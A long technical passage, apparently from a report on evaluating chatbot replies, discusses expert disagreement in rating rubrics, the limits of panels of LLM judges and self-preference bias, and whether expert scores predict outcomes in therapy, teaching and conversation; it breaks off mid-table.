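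Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the marks into three parts. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4%, because few physicians were much more generous than the rest. The criterion explained 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

They treat that remainder as disagreement and inconsistency over particular cases, but it must also contain real differences between replies. Some replies meet a criterion and others don't, and graders are supposed to notice. Their other figures allow a rough split. Two physicians marking the same case differ about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no marks the variance within cases is half that rate. The total variance is 0.18, so the share due to disagreement is:

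$$\frac{0.22/2}{0.18} \approx 0.61$$

The remaining 39% comes from differences between cases that the physicians agree on. The criterion accounts for 15.8 points of that, which leaves about 23. So the 81.8% left over consists of roughly 23 points of real differences between replies and 59 points of disagreement that general leniency can't explain.

Disagreements between physicians were hard to predict. The criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, and no two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably. A model using features such as reply length scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models using numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

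The clearest clue came from labels that a separate group of physicians had attached to some of the conversations. Experts disagreed on 13.2% of cases where these physicians saw no uncertainty, and on 13.4% where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity. The rate was 28.0% where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, which makes the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty.

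This makes missing information a plausible cause of disagreement, but the study didn't test whether adding the missing details improves agreement. It compared different conversations, and those with gaps may also have had criteria that are harder to apply. Cases about whether a reply should seek more context had the highest split rate of any group, at 30.0%. The labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement might remain even if every gap were filled.

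Physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled and that a good reply should admit it. The result for medical ambiguity doesn't show that they would also agree on how blunt to be with a frightened patient.

### What each design can detect

The two studies' findings may be compatible, even though the psychiatrists' personal standards made a large difference and the physicians' identities made very little. The 2.4% in HealthBench measures only how generous each physician was overall. A physician who was strict about disclaimers and relaxed about tone could still have an average pass rate. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for physicians being strict on some criteria and lenient on others, about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criterion moved to that term. This suggests that such personal standards matter roughly three times as much as general leniency,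 although the paper mentions this only in passing.

In 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, only two physicians marked the reply, so a split is usually one against one and we can't tell which of them is unusual. The large number of physicians does show that extreme leniency is rare. The three psychiatrists all scored everything, so their consistent differences are easy to see, but three people can't show how common each standard is in the profession. The tasks also differed, since a yes-or-no mark on a specific criterion leaves less room for personal philosophy than a 1-to-5 empathy score.

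Neither study had anyone score the same reply twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that individual physicians' inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the remaining disagreement, but that is a guess extrapolated from the pathologists. A better study would ask a few dozen clinicians to score the same hundred conversations twice, give a random half of the clinicians extra context, and interview them all at the end.

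The clinicians who rate ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI also disagree. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's May 2026 update on sensitive conversations gives no new agreement figure.

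The range of 71% to 77% is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. If the clinicians approved half the replies, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved 80%, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI doesn't report the share they approved, so the range could reflect moderate agreement beyond chance or almost none.

The same post reports that automated evaluations found the new GPT-5 model 91% compliant on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Compliance here means following OpenAI's own guidelines, so the 91% isn't the share of replies that a clinician would approve. We also can't assume that the 71% to 77% applies to the test in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), because that test, built with more than 80 licensed experts, covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

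### When one expert would accept two scores

A single supervisor may also think that a pass and a fail are both defensible for the same reply. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most rating forms hide it, because they make the rater pick one answer.

Suppose the service grades warmth as pass or fail and tests two judges on 100 conversations (invented numbers). The supervisors think only a pass is defensible in 50, only a fail in 20, and either in 30. When they have to choose one grade on the form, they give the helper the benefit of the doubt and pass all 30.

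| Grades the supervisors accept | Conversations | Passed by judge A | Passed by judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a pass | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Only a fail | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Either | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Judge A matches the supervisors' single grades in 92 conversations and judge B in 68, so the service would choose A. If the supervisors instead tick every grade they would accept, A gives an acceptable grade in 92 conversations and B in 98. B is the better judge of the clear cases, and it matched fewer single grades only because it resolves doubtful cases in the opposite direction from the supervisors.

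Which judge suits the service depends on which conversations it wants to flag. If it wants to review every conversation that a competent supervisor might fail, judge B finds 49 of the 50 and judge A finds 12. If it wants to flag only conversations that could not reasonably pass, B flags too many, because it fails 30 that could. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the people who use the judge should make this choice, instead of leaving it to the habits of whoever filled in the form.

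Collecting more pass/fail grades can't recover the lost information. If 60% of supervisors pass a conversation, it might be that 60% think only a pass is right and 40% think only a fail is, or that all of them would accept either and 60% happened to choose a pass. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these situations unless the form says what to do when several answers are reasonable. A simple solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell supervisors to use it whenever both a pass and a fail are defensible. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it.

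The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports tests of nine commercial models on eleven rating tasks. Standard validation sometimes led to the choice of a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using all acceptable ratings. The evidence for this figure needs some care because, in one analysis of toxic online comments, the researchers had only forced choices and had to assume how many people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the right filtering decision for 61% of comments and Mistral Small for 6%. If 30% would have, the figures were 55% and 84%. The ranking therefore depended on an assumption that couldn't be checked against the data, which is a good reason to ask raters directly but a weak basis for calling either judge better.

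Asking supervisors for every score they would accept also helps to diagnose disagreement. If one would accept 3 or 4 for warmth and the other 4 or 5, both would accept a 4, and their apparent dispute came partly from a form that allowed only one score. Psychiatrist C would probably not have accepted a 4 for boundaries without an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI. In that case the dispute is real, and letting supervisors choose several scores won't resolve it.

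If a supervisor accepts every possible score, any judge will appear to agree with them perfectly, so the service should report how often its supervisors accept more than one score. It can also ask the judge for all the scores it would accept and compare them with the supervisor's.

### Choosing a remedy

Narrowing the criterion is usually the easiest fix, so it is worth trying first. It works when experts are answering different questions without realising it, as with the bundled rule on boundaries. The gains may be modest where the criteria are already fairly specific. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more often on criteria that called for value judgements, but a model that included this factor, along with the lengths of the criterion and the reply, explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. A narrow rule can also settle a professional argument by accident if the person writing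 it belongs to one side.

Adding context makes sense when raters have to imagine the person. As one psychiatrist told Jafari and colleagues, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The judge needs the same context as the experts, and both should have only the information the helper or chatbot had at the time. If supervisors learn that the user is 14 but the chatbot had no way to tell, they may fail a sensible reply. When the helper lacked an important detail, the rubric can include whether they tried to find it out.

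Reporting the spread means keeping scores of 2, 4 and 4 as they are. The service can then train or prompt its judge to estimate how many supervisors would pass a conversation, instead of giving one verdict. Jafari and colleagues also suggest sending contested cases to a person. That is sensible when several experts have already scored the case, but for a new conversation someone has to predict the disagreement, and attempts to do so in HealthBench were barely better than guessing. Sending every conversation about suicide or psychosis to a person is cruder but more likely to work.

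Another possibility is to keep a separate standard for each professional framework. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts declare their framework before they start, so that each score can be labeled with it. A crisis line could then use a judge built on scores from experts who put safety first. The choice is harder for a general chatbot, because its next user could be either curious or in danger.

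A service should check whether experts' stated frameworks predict how they score. Psychiatrists A and B both described their theoretical orientation as biopsychosocial, meaning they consider biological, psychological and social causes together, but they scored differently. The service should recruit at least two experts for each framework and see whether they agree more with each other than with experts from other frameworks. If they don't, a judge trained on their scores will mostly learn the experts' personal scoring habits.

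The last option is to give no overall score. For boundaries, even the average of three psychiatrists' ratings had a reliability of only 0.223. A report could instead say whether the reply included a disclaimer and whether it recommended professional help. A supervisor reviewing one conversation loses little without the score, but someone choosing between two chatbots loses more, and a developer who wants a training signal will still need a number.

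### Whether to average

That number is usually an average. Suppose a reply recommends a doctor but has no disclaimer, and A gives it 4 for boundaries while C gives it 2. The mean is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still slightly too directive. That description is wrong, and neither psychiatrist believes it. The same can happen with more serious choices. If one expert wants the chatbot to send a suicidal user to emergency services at once and another wants it to keep the person talking, a reply that partly does both may satisfy neither expert.

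There is still a reasonable case for averaging the scores, partly because it makes them more reliable. Across all the psychiatrists' scores, the ICC rises from 0.269 for one rater to 0.525 for the average of three, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

Averaging also changes a ranking little when experts differ mainly in strictness. C gave nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries, which lowers almost all the averages by a similar amount, so the level of the averages is a compromise but A and B mostly determine the order. Where several views are defensible and nobody has the authority to choose between them, giving each expert equal weight is a fair rule, and the replies that all of them like will rank highest.

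Jafari and colleagues object that averaging is a policy choice presented as a neutral calculation. They are right, but taking a majority vote or following the most senior psychiatrist is also a policy choice. The average will often be good enough for comparing two chatbots. It is riskier when scores are judged against a fixed cut-off, because the result then depends on whose strictness the service adopts. In both cases the service should publish the individual scores alongside the average.

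## Whether agreement among several judges can replace agreement with experts

Expert scores are expensive to collect, and the experts may still disagree. An alternative is to have several language models grade each conversation and to trust a score when they all give it. However, the models can agree either because they have all recognised good practice or because they have all made the same mistake.

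### What averaging removes

A panel of judges is a group of language models that grade the same conversation, and a team combines their scores by averaging or voting. Averaging cancels some of the random error in each judge's scores. Using a panel also means the team doesn't have to pay experts and depends less on one supplier, whose next upgrade might change the pass rate overnight, as happened at MagicSchool. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites 2024 experiments by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller models from different companies outperformed single large judges on six datasets.

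As with panels of supervisors, averaging leaves any errors that the members share. Suppose each judge's warmth scores have an error variance of 0.50 (invented numbers). Of this, 0.20 comes from mistakes that all the judges make on the same conversations, such as taking a stock phrase for warmth, and 0.30 from mistakes that each makes independently. For an average of $k$ judges:

$$\text{error variance} = 0.20 + \frac{0.30}{k}$$

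| Judges averaged | Typical error, in points | Typical error if no mistakes were shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Going from nine judges to a hundred barely improves accuracy. Averaging doesn't reduce uniform leniency, so if every judge scores 0.6 points too high, their average does too. Shared mistakes also make the judges agree more closely, so without expert scores a team can't tell whether close agreement comes from accurate grading or shared mistakes.

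### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli measured how much the errors of judges on real panels overlap. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 items from each of three reasoning datasets. In two of the datasets, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled every item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if its label differed from their most common one.

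On the first dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\times 0.391} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Adding judges can't raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new judges make different errors. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while nine independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. Differences in how hard people found the items explained only 7% of this gap.

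The best single judge scored 71.8% on that dataset and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best judge. The average judge on the first dataset scored about 67.5%, so a team without labels would still have done better with the panel than with a randomly chosen judge.

Unanimity was much weaker evidence that an answer was right than it looks. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right, which left 29 wrong. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right almost every time.

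Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 models on the same kinds of task and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They also compared the panel's spread of answers with the spread among the hundred people, and the 32 models came about as close as two to four randomly chosen people would. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with models whose errors were less similar raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But finding those replacements required human labels, and Li and colleagues measured the gain on the same items they had used to choose them.

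### Agreement between judges and between people

Those tasks have short, fixed answers. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to grading conversations, using 1,182 chatbot answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people independently rated each answer on three rubrics, and five models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok-4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored the answers on the same rubrics. One rubric, task quality, covers requirements that a rater can verify. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content), as subjective.

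The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the scores of two judges, a judge and a person, or two people.

| Rubric | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On the subjective rubrics, judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but judges and people agreed much less. Noisy scoring can't explain this gap. If judges and people were measuring the same quality and differed only through independent random errors, the correlation between them on linguistic acceptability would be about 0.36, the geometric mean of the correlations within each group (0.356 and 0.357), but it was 0.207. For task quality, the same calculation gives 0.50 and the actual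 correlation was 0.418, so even there the match was less complete than the 88% figure suggests.

The geometric analysis treats each rater's scores as an arrow and measures the angle between arrows. On a single rubric, the cosine of that angle is the correlation, so the angles can be converted back into correlations. To test the effect of averaging, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two people. The last column below is an estimate from the correlations between people.

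| Correlation with two people's average | One judge | Five judges averaged | One person | Five people averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Averaging the judges' scores clearly helped, and on task quality the panel did better than a single person. On the other two rubrics, Mukherjee and colleagues project that no number of similar judges would match one person. That projection is fragile for hallucinations, because it puts an unlimited panel at 0.43 and a person at 0.44. The gap between five judges and five people is wider.

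The contrast between verifiable and subjective criteria rests on only one verifiable rubric. The results also varied by language. In Bengali, judges agreed far more with each other than with people, while in Telugu there was almost no difference. Agreement was worse in a second dataset, of medical advice in three languages, where the average correlation was 0.18 between judges and 0.09 between judges and people. But the ratings from its 15 annotators were merged into a single set, so we can't tell how much the annotators agreed with each other.

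A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people provide the scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

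If judges disagree because a rubric is vague, a team could use the disagreements to find and rewrite the vague clauses without consulting an expert. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in October 2026 in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and tests before the evaluation began, but recorded them in their own version-controlled file rather than an outside registry.

The panel consisted of three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim split each rubric into small clauses and had every judge pass or fail practice items on each clause. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. The judges applied six versions of the rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations from HealthBench and replies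 in casual chats. The 129,770 requests cost about $237 in total, and this low cost makes panels attractive.

| Change after rewriting the disputed clauses | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Casual chats | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Han and Kim had decided to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero. The change on the news summaries met both conditions, with an interval from 0.046 to 0.092. Rewriting the control clauses produced almost no gain, so choosing the disputed ones mattered. But the judges came no closer to the experts' ranking of the summaries. The interval for that change ran from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small improvement or a slightly larger loss is possible. On the other two datasets, neither agreement among judges nor agreement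 with people met its threshold. HealthBench was a weak test because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of its items.

Han and Kim attribute this to the rewriting model having no information about which meaning the human raters had in mind. Suppose the support service's judges disagree about whether "Are you keeping yourself safe tonight?" counts as asking about suicide. If a rewritten clause stated that it does, the judges would agree perfectly, but the supervisors would still fail those conversations. Clearer instructions did bring models closer to people in the Cold War study by Nakamura and colleagues, but the human coders in that study had helped write the instructions.

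### Conventions missing from the rubric

AI judges can agree with each other and still differ from people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for such cases by comparing two very different kinds of judge on nine sets of texts that people had already graded. The first kind was decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. They tested two of these, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The second kind was fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

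The judges made many of the same errors despite their different designs. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded scales and checked how the three language models had answered. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. Pooling the judges' verdicts never gave a clear improvement over the most accurate judge.

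The errors seemed to arise because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, while the judges applied the text literally. One dataset contains essays by teenagers learning English, and its middle grade for grammar is "Some errors in grammar and usage." The raters had trained on such essays and probably knew how many errors to expect from a learner. The rubric given to the judges described the top grade as native-like, and Jev and the three language models graded the essays one to two levels too low. In a dataset of chats, one criterion was whether a reply made good use of a supplied fact, but no fact had been supplied for 18 of the replies. The raters passed all 18, while Jev failed 16 of them.

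The literal reading is sometimes better. Two of three raters gave the top grade for accuracy to an answer claiming that an SD card needs no power supply. Jev and all three language models gave it a lower grade.

Rao and Callison-Burch found these conventions by inspecting errors, so they treat this explanation as exploratory. They list other possible causes that their data can't separate, including assumptions the models picked up from similar training data, a reluctance to give top grades, and disagreement among the raters themselves. The Decider's results also complicate the explanation. It received the same essay rubric with no examples, yet one version matched the raters' grades 51.0% of the time, about as often as one rater matched the other. Giving the judges sample essays for each grade, or giving the bare rubric to untrained people, would help show whether missing conventions caused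 the errors.

Such a convention could easily exist at the support service. If a person left the chat abruptly, supervisors might still pass the helper on the clause about agreeing a next step, because the helper had no chance to propose one. If nobody has written that down, every judge will fail those conversations. Han and Kim's procedure would leave the clause unchanged, because the judges agree on it.

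### Preference for their own output

Judges also tend to favour text that they or related models wrote. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 positions on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, in simulated consultations with patients. Removing the rubric barely changed the effect, and revealing the models' names reduced it slightly.

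Precise criteria don't prevent self-preference bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to miss a broken rule when the text was their own. On HealthBench, where the criteria are less objective, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The two Llama judges, however, were harsher on their own answers.

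Judges can also favour text from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models, with no judge grading its own text. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in that family than from other judges. Judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that familiarity is part of the cause. Mukherjee and colleagues found no family preference in their medical data, so a team should check its own judges.

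A mixed panel dilutes a judge's preference for its own answers. If all eight of Ansari and colleagues' judges ranked the answers, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own would improve their average position by 2.94/8, or about 0.37. Leaving out any judge related to the chatbot under test is better still. Neither step removes preferences that all the judges share. In the same study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 positions better. Longer answers may have been more complete, but comparing judges with one another can't show whether they were, and the physicians' review was unfinished. The psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' study preferred short answers.

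### Using a panel alongside experts

A panel of judges is a reasonable way to reduce noise once a team has some expert scores. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, using five judges instead of one raised the squared correlation with people's scores on task quality from 0.24 to 0.39, a worthwhile gain for a few more model calls. On linguistic acceptability, it rose from 0.06 to 0.15, still below Arawjo's minimum of 0.2.

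Checking where a panel disagrees is also an easy way to find unstable conversations and unclear criteria. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to locate ambiguous clauses, then asking people what those clauses should mean. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria where judges disagreed, so experts should review those criteria first.

Agreement among AI judges cannot show that their scores match an expert's, that they mean the same thing by a 3 for warmth as a supervisor does, or that a conversation they all pass deserves to pass. To check this, experts need to grade conversations the judges agree on as well as those they dispute. Suppose five judges unanimously pass 7,000 of the service's conversations on agreeing a next step, and supervisors grade a random 200 of them without seeing the verdicts. If the supervisors fail 18, then about 9% of the unanimous passes, or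 about 630 conversations, are wrong. Supervisors would have found none of these errors if they had graded only the disputed conversations.

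## When agreement with experts is evidence of quality

Supervisors don't see what happens to people after the conversations they grade. Testing whether agreement with supervisors indicates quality therefore requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from them.

The right measure of quality depends on the field. In therapy, it is whether the client recovers, which researchers usually check by measuring symptoms before and after treatment. In medicine, it is whether the patient gets safe treatment. The patient's health afterwards doesn't reliably show this, because many illnesses pass by themselves even after a careless consultation, and a careful one can still end badly. In teaching, it is whether the pupil learns. In casual conversation, the two people talking are the best judges of whether it was worth having.

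### Skilled therapy and recovery

Psychotherapy researchers distinguish adherence (whether the therapist used the treatment's prescribed methods) from competence (how skilfully the therapist used them). *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies. Adherence correlated with clients' outcomes at 0.02 and competence at 0.07, and neither figure differed reliably from zero. If half of all clients recover and raters call half of the therapy skilled, a correlation of 0.07 means that 53.5% of clients recover with skilled therapy and 46.5% with the rest.

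By comparison, Fluckiger, Wampold and Horvath (2018) found that in face-to-face therapy, outcome had a correlation of 0.278 with the therapeutic alliance, which is the working relationship between therapist and client. Webb and colleagues found a stronger link between competence and outcome in studies that didn't adjust for the alliance. Raters may therefore be crediting therapists with skill when therapist and client simply get on well. But skill may also help build the alliance, in which case adjusting for the alliance removes part of the real benefit of skill.

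Results varied between studies more than chance would explain, and the link with competence was stronger in studies of depression, so the averages don't apply equally to every treatment. The true correlations could also be higher than these averages, for several reasons.

One is restricted range. Clinical trials train and supervise their therapists closely, which leaves few bad ones to compare with the good ones. If $r$ is the correlation in ordinary practice and $u$ is the spread of competence in a trial divided by the spread in ordinary practice, the trial will find:

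$$r_{\text{trial}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

Restricted range could easily hide a modest effect, but it would have to be extreme to hide a large one. Halving the spread among therapists reduces a correlation of 0.14 to 0.07. For a correlation of 0.30 to fall to 0.07, the trial's therapists would have to vary less than a quarter as much as ordinary ones.

Therapists also adapt to their clients. They may work hardest with the people least likely to recover, or a clinic may send those people to its best staff. In this invented example, skilled therapy helps both kinds of client, but the totals show no benefit.

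| Clients who recover | With skilled therapy | With less skilled therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier clients | 30 of 40 | 48 of 80 |
| Harder clients | 24 of 60 | 6 of 20 |
| All clients | 54 of 100 | 54 of 100 |

The bias can also favour the therapist, because a cooperative client makes a therapist look skilled. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* checked for this and found that competence strongly predicted improvement (standardised coefficient 0.79), and that how difficult the clients were didn't explain the link.

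*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* discusses standardised role-plays, which remove differences between clients by giving every therapist the same acted patient. Simulated users in chatbot tests have the same advantage, but they can't recover, so someone would still have to check whether a chatbot that scores well with them also helps real people.

A correlation can also miss a curved relationship. Therapists who adhere too little leave out important parts of the treatment, and those who adhere too closely may not adapt it to the individual client. If clients do best somewhere in the middle, adherence could matter a good deal and still have a correlation near zero with outcomes.

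### Later studies of therapy

Power, Noble and colleagues (2022) reviewed 62 studies in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*. They added integrity, which combines adherence, competence and how distinct the treatment is kept from other kinds. They also separated ordinary analyses from hierarchical ones, which account for some therapists getting better results than others whatever methods they use. The table gives correlations with outcome and 95% intervals.

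| | Ordinary analyses | Hierarchical analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16) | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25) |
| Competence | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21) |
| Integrity | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43) |

Power and colleagues conclude that competence and integrity matter for outcomes. The evidence for competence is better than it was in 2010, partly because newer studies use better rating scales. But the link between competence and outcomes nearly disappears in the hierarchical analyses, which suggests that competence ratings may partly reflect who the therapist is. Those analyses covered only 517 patients, and their interval still includes 0.17, so they are inconclusive. Each result for integrity comes from only three or four samples, and the studies defined integrity in different ways.

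The link between competence and outcome may be stronger in CBT. Power and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of seven CBT studies that found a correlation of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. In therapy for children and adolescents, Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence*, found the reverse of the adult pattern. Adherence had a small but reliable correlation with outcome (0.096), while competence had none, though only nine studies had measured competence.

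Single studies are a poor guide here. The studies reviewed by Power and colleagues averaged about 90 patients, enough to detect a correlation of 0.29 four times out of five. A study would need about 270 patients to detect a correlation of 0.17 as reliably, and about 1,600 to detect one of 0.07. If a clinic follows 50 clients and finds no link between its supervisors' scores and recovery, that is very weak evidence that no link exists.

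A judge that agrees with experts doesn't automatically share even their modest link with recovery. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.70 with the experts', and the experts' correlate at 0.17 with recovery. If the judge's departures from the experts have nothing to do with recovery, its own correlation with recovery will be 0.70 × 0.17, or about 0.12. But they may have something to do with it, and the possible range is wide:

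$$0.70 \times 0.17 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.70^2)(1-0.17^2)} = 0.12 \pm 0.70$$

The extremes are unlikely, but the judge could plausibly predict recovery better than the experts do, or not at all. To find out, the service has to compare the judge's own scores with outcomes.

### Good lessons and learning

The largest study of teaching is *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012), from the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, which the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded. Some 900 trained raters used five published rubrics to score 7,491 videos of lessons by 1,333 teachers. The researchers defined a learning gain as the difference between a pupil's test score and the score predicted by the pupil's earlier results, background and classmates. They compared each teacher's scores with the gains of a different group of that teacher's pupils, so that one unruly class couldn't affect both figures.

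Teachers with higher scores had pupils who learned more, but the link was weak. Correlations with the previous year's gains were 0.09–0.27 in maths and 0.06–0.08 in English, depending on the rubric. Allowing for random variation in the gains raised the correlations to 0.12–0.34 in maths and 0.09–0.12 in English.

Weak correlations can still matter when a school compares groups of teachers. In maths, pupils taught the previous year by the top-scoring quarter of teachers had gained 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations more than pupils taught by the bottom quarter. The MET project equates 0.25 standard deviations with a year of schooling, so the difference equals between a fifth and just under half of a year. In English, the difference was at most 0.03 standard deviations.

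The scores are much less informative about an individual teacher. With one rater watching one lesson, only 14% to 37% of the variation in overall scores came from lasting differences between teachers. *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (Guarino and Stacy, 2012) calculates that even at 37%, a teacher who is one standard deviation better than average has a 22% chance of scoring below average. Averaging four lessons, each with a different rater, raised the share to between 39% and 67%. A supervisor who grades one session per therapist may face the same problem, because agreement on the grade doesn't show that the session was typical.

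Pupils' opinions were more informative than the raters'. In maths, a survey of pupils correlated at 0.37 with their teacher's underlying effect on learning in another class, compared with 0.16 to 0.26 for the raters' rubric scores. Pupils see the teacher all year, while the raters saw a few videos, so this doesn't show that pupils are better judges of a single lesson. But it is a good reason to ask clients and learners as well as experts.

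Some parts of the rubrics predicted learning better than others. *The content, predictive power, and potential bias in five widely used teacher observation instruments* (Gill, Shoji and colleagues, 2016) reports adjusted correlations with learning of 0.28 for classroom management and 0.13 for content understanding, using the same project's data. An overall score that weights the two equally gives the weaker predictor a lot of influence.

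Gill and colleagues also used a part of the project that assigned teachers to classes at random. On two of the three rubrics for English lessons, teachers assigned more pupils from racial or ethnic minorities received lower scores. The raters may have been biased, or the teachers may have taught those classes less well. If the raters were biased, they could agree perfectly and still be marking teachers down because of which pupils they taught.

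The random assignment should also have shown whether higher-scoring teachers cause more learning. *Examining Teacher Effectiveness Using Classroom Observation Scores* (Garrett and Steinberg, 2015) found that scores on one rubric correlated with achievement. But not every class kept its assigned teacher, and teachers' scores were only modestly stable from year to year, so the study couldn't firmly establish causation.

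### Whether strangers enjoyed talking

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) compared judges directly with the people in the conversation rather than with experts. It used the CANDOR corpus, a collection of 1,656 recorded video calls between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes. Each participant filled in a long survey afterwards.

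The study takes its measure of success from *Acoustic and Facial Markers of Perceived Conversational Success in Spontaneous Speech* (Withanage, Redcay and Espy-Wilson, 2026). The measure averages eleven survey items into a score from 0 to 1. The items include how the participant felt at the beginning, middle and end, how enjoyable the call was, and how much the two people liked each other. Scores of 0.9 or more count as high success and scores of 0.6 or less as low, which gives 91 high and 35 low conversations, with 1,510 in between. This is a reasonable measure of whether strangers had a good time, but it would be a poor measure of success in therapy, where a useful session can be unpleasant.

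Züfle and colleagues tested four fairly small open models, which scored single conversations from 0 to 10 and chose the more successful conversation in each pair. The table shows each model's best result with text or audio (Phi-4 used audio). Clear pairs contain a high-success and a low-success conversation, and the conversations in ordinary pairs differ by more than 0.1.

| | Correlation with participants | Clear pairs, single | Clear pairs, paired | Ordinary pairs, single | Ordinary pairs, paired |
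|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.32 | 93.6% | 50.0% | 66.3% | 50.0% |
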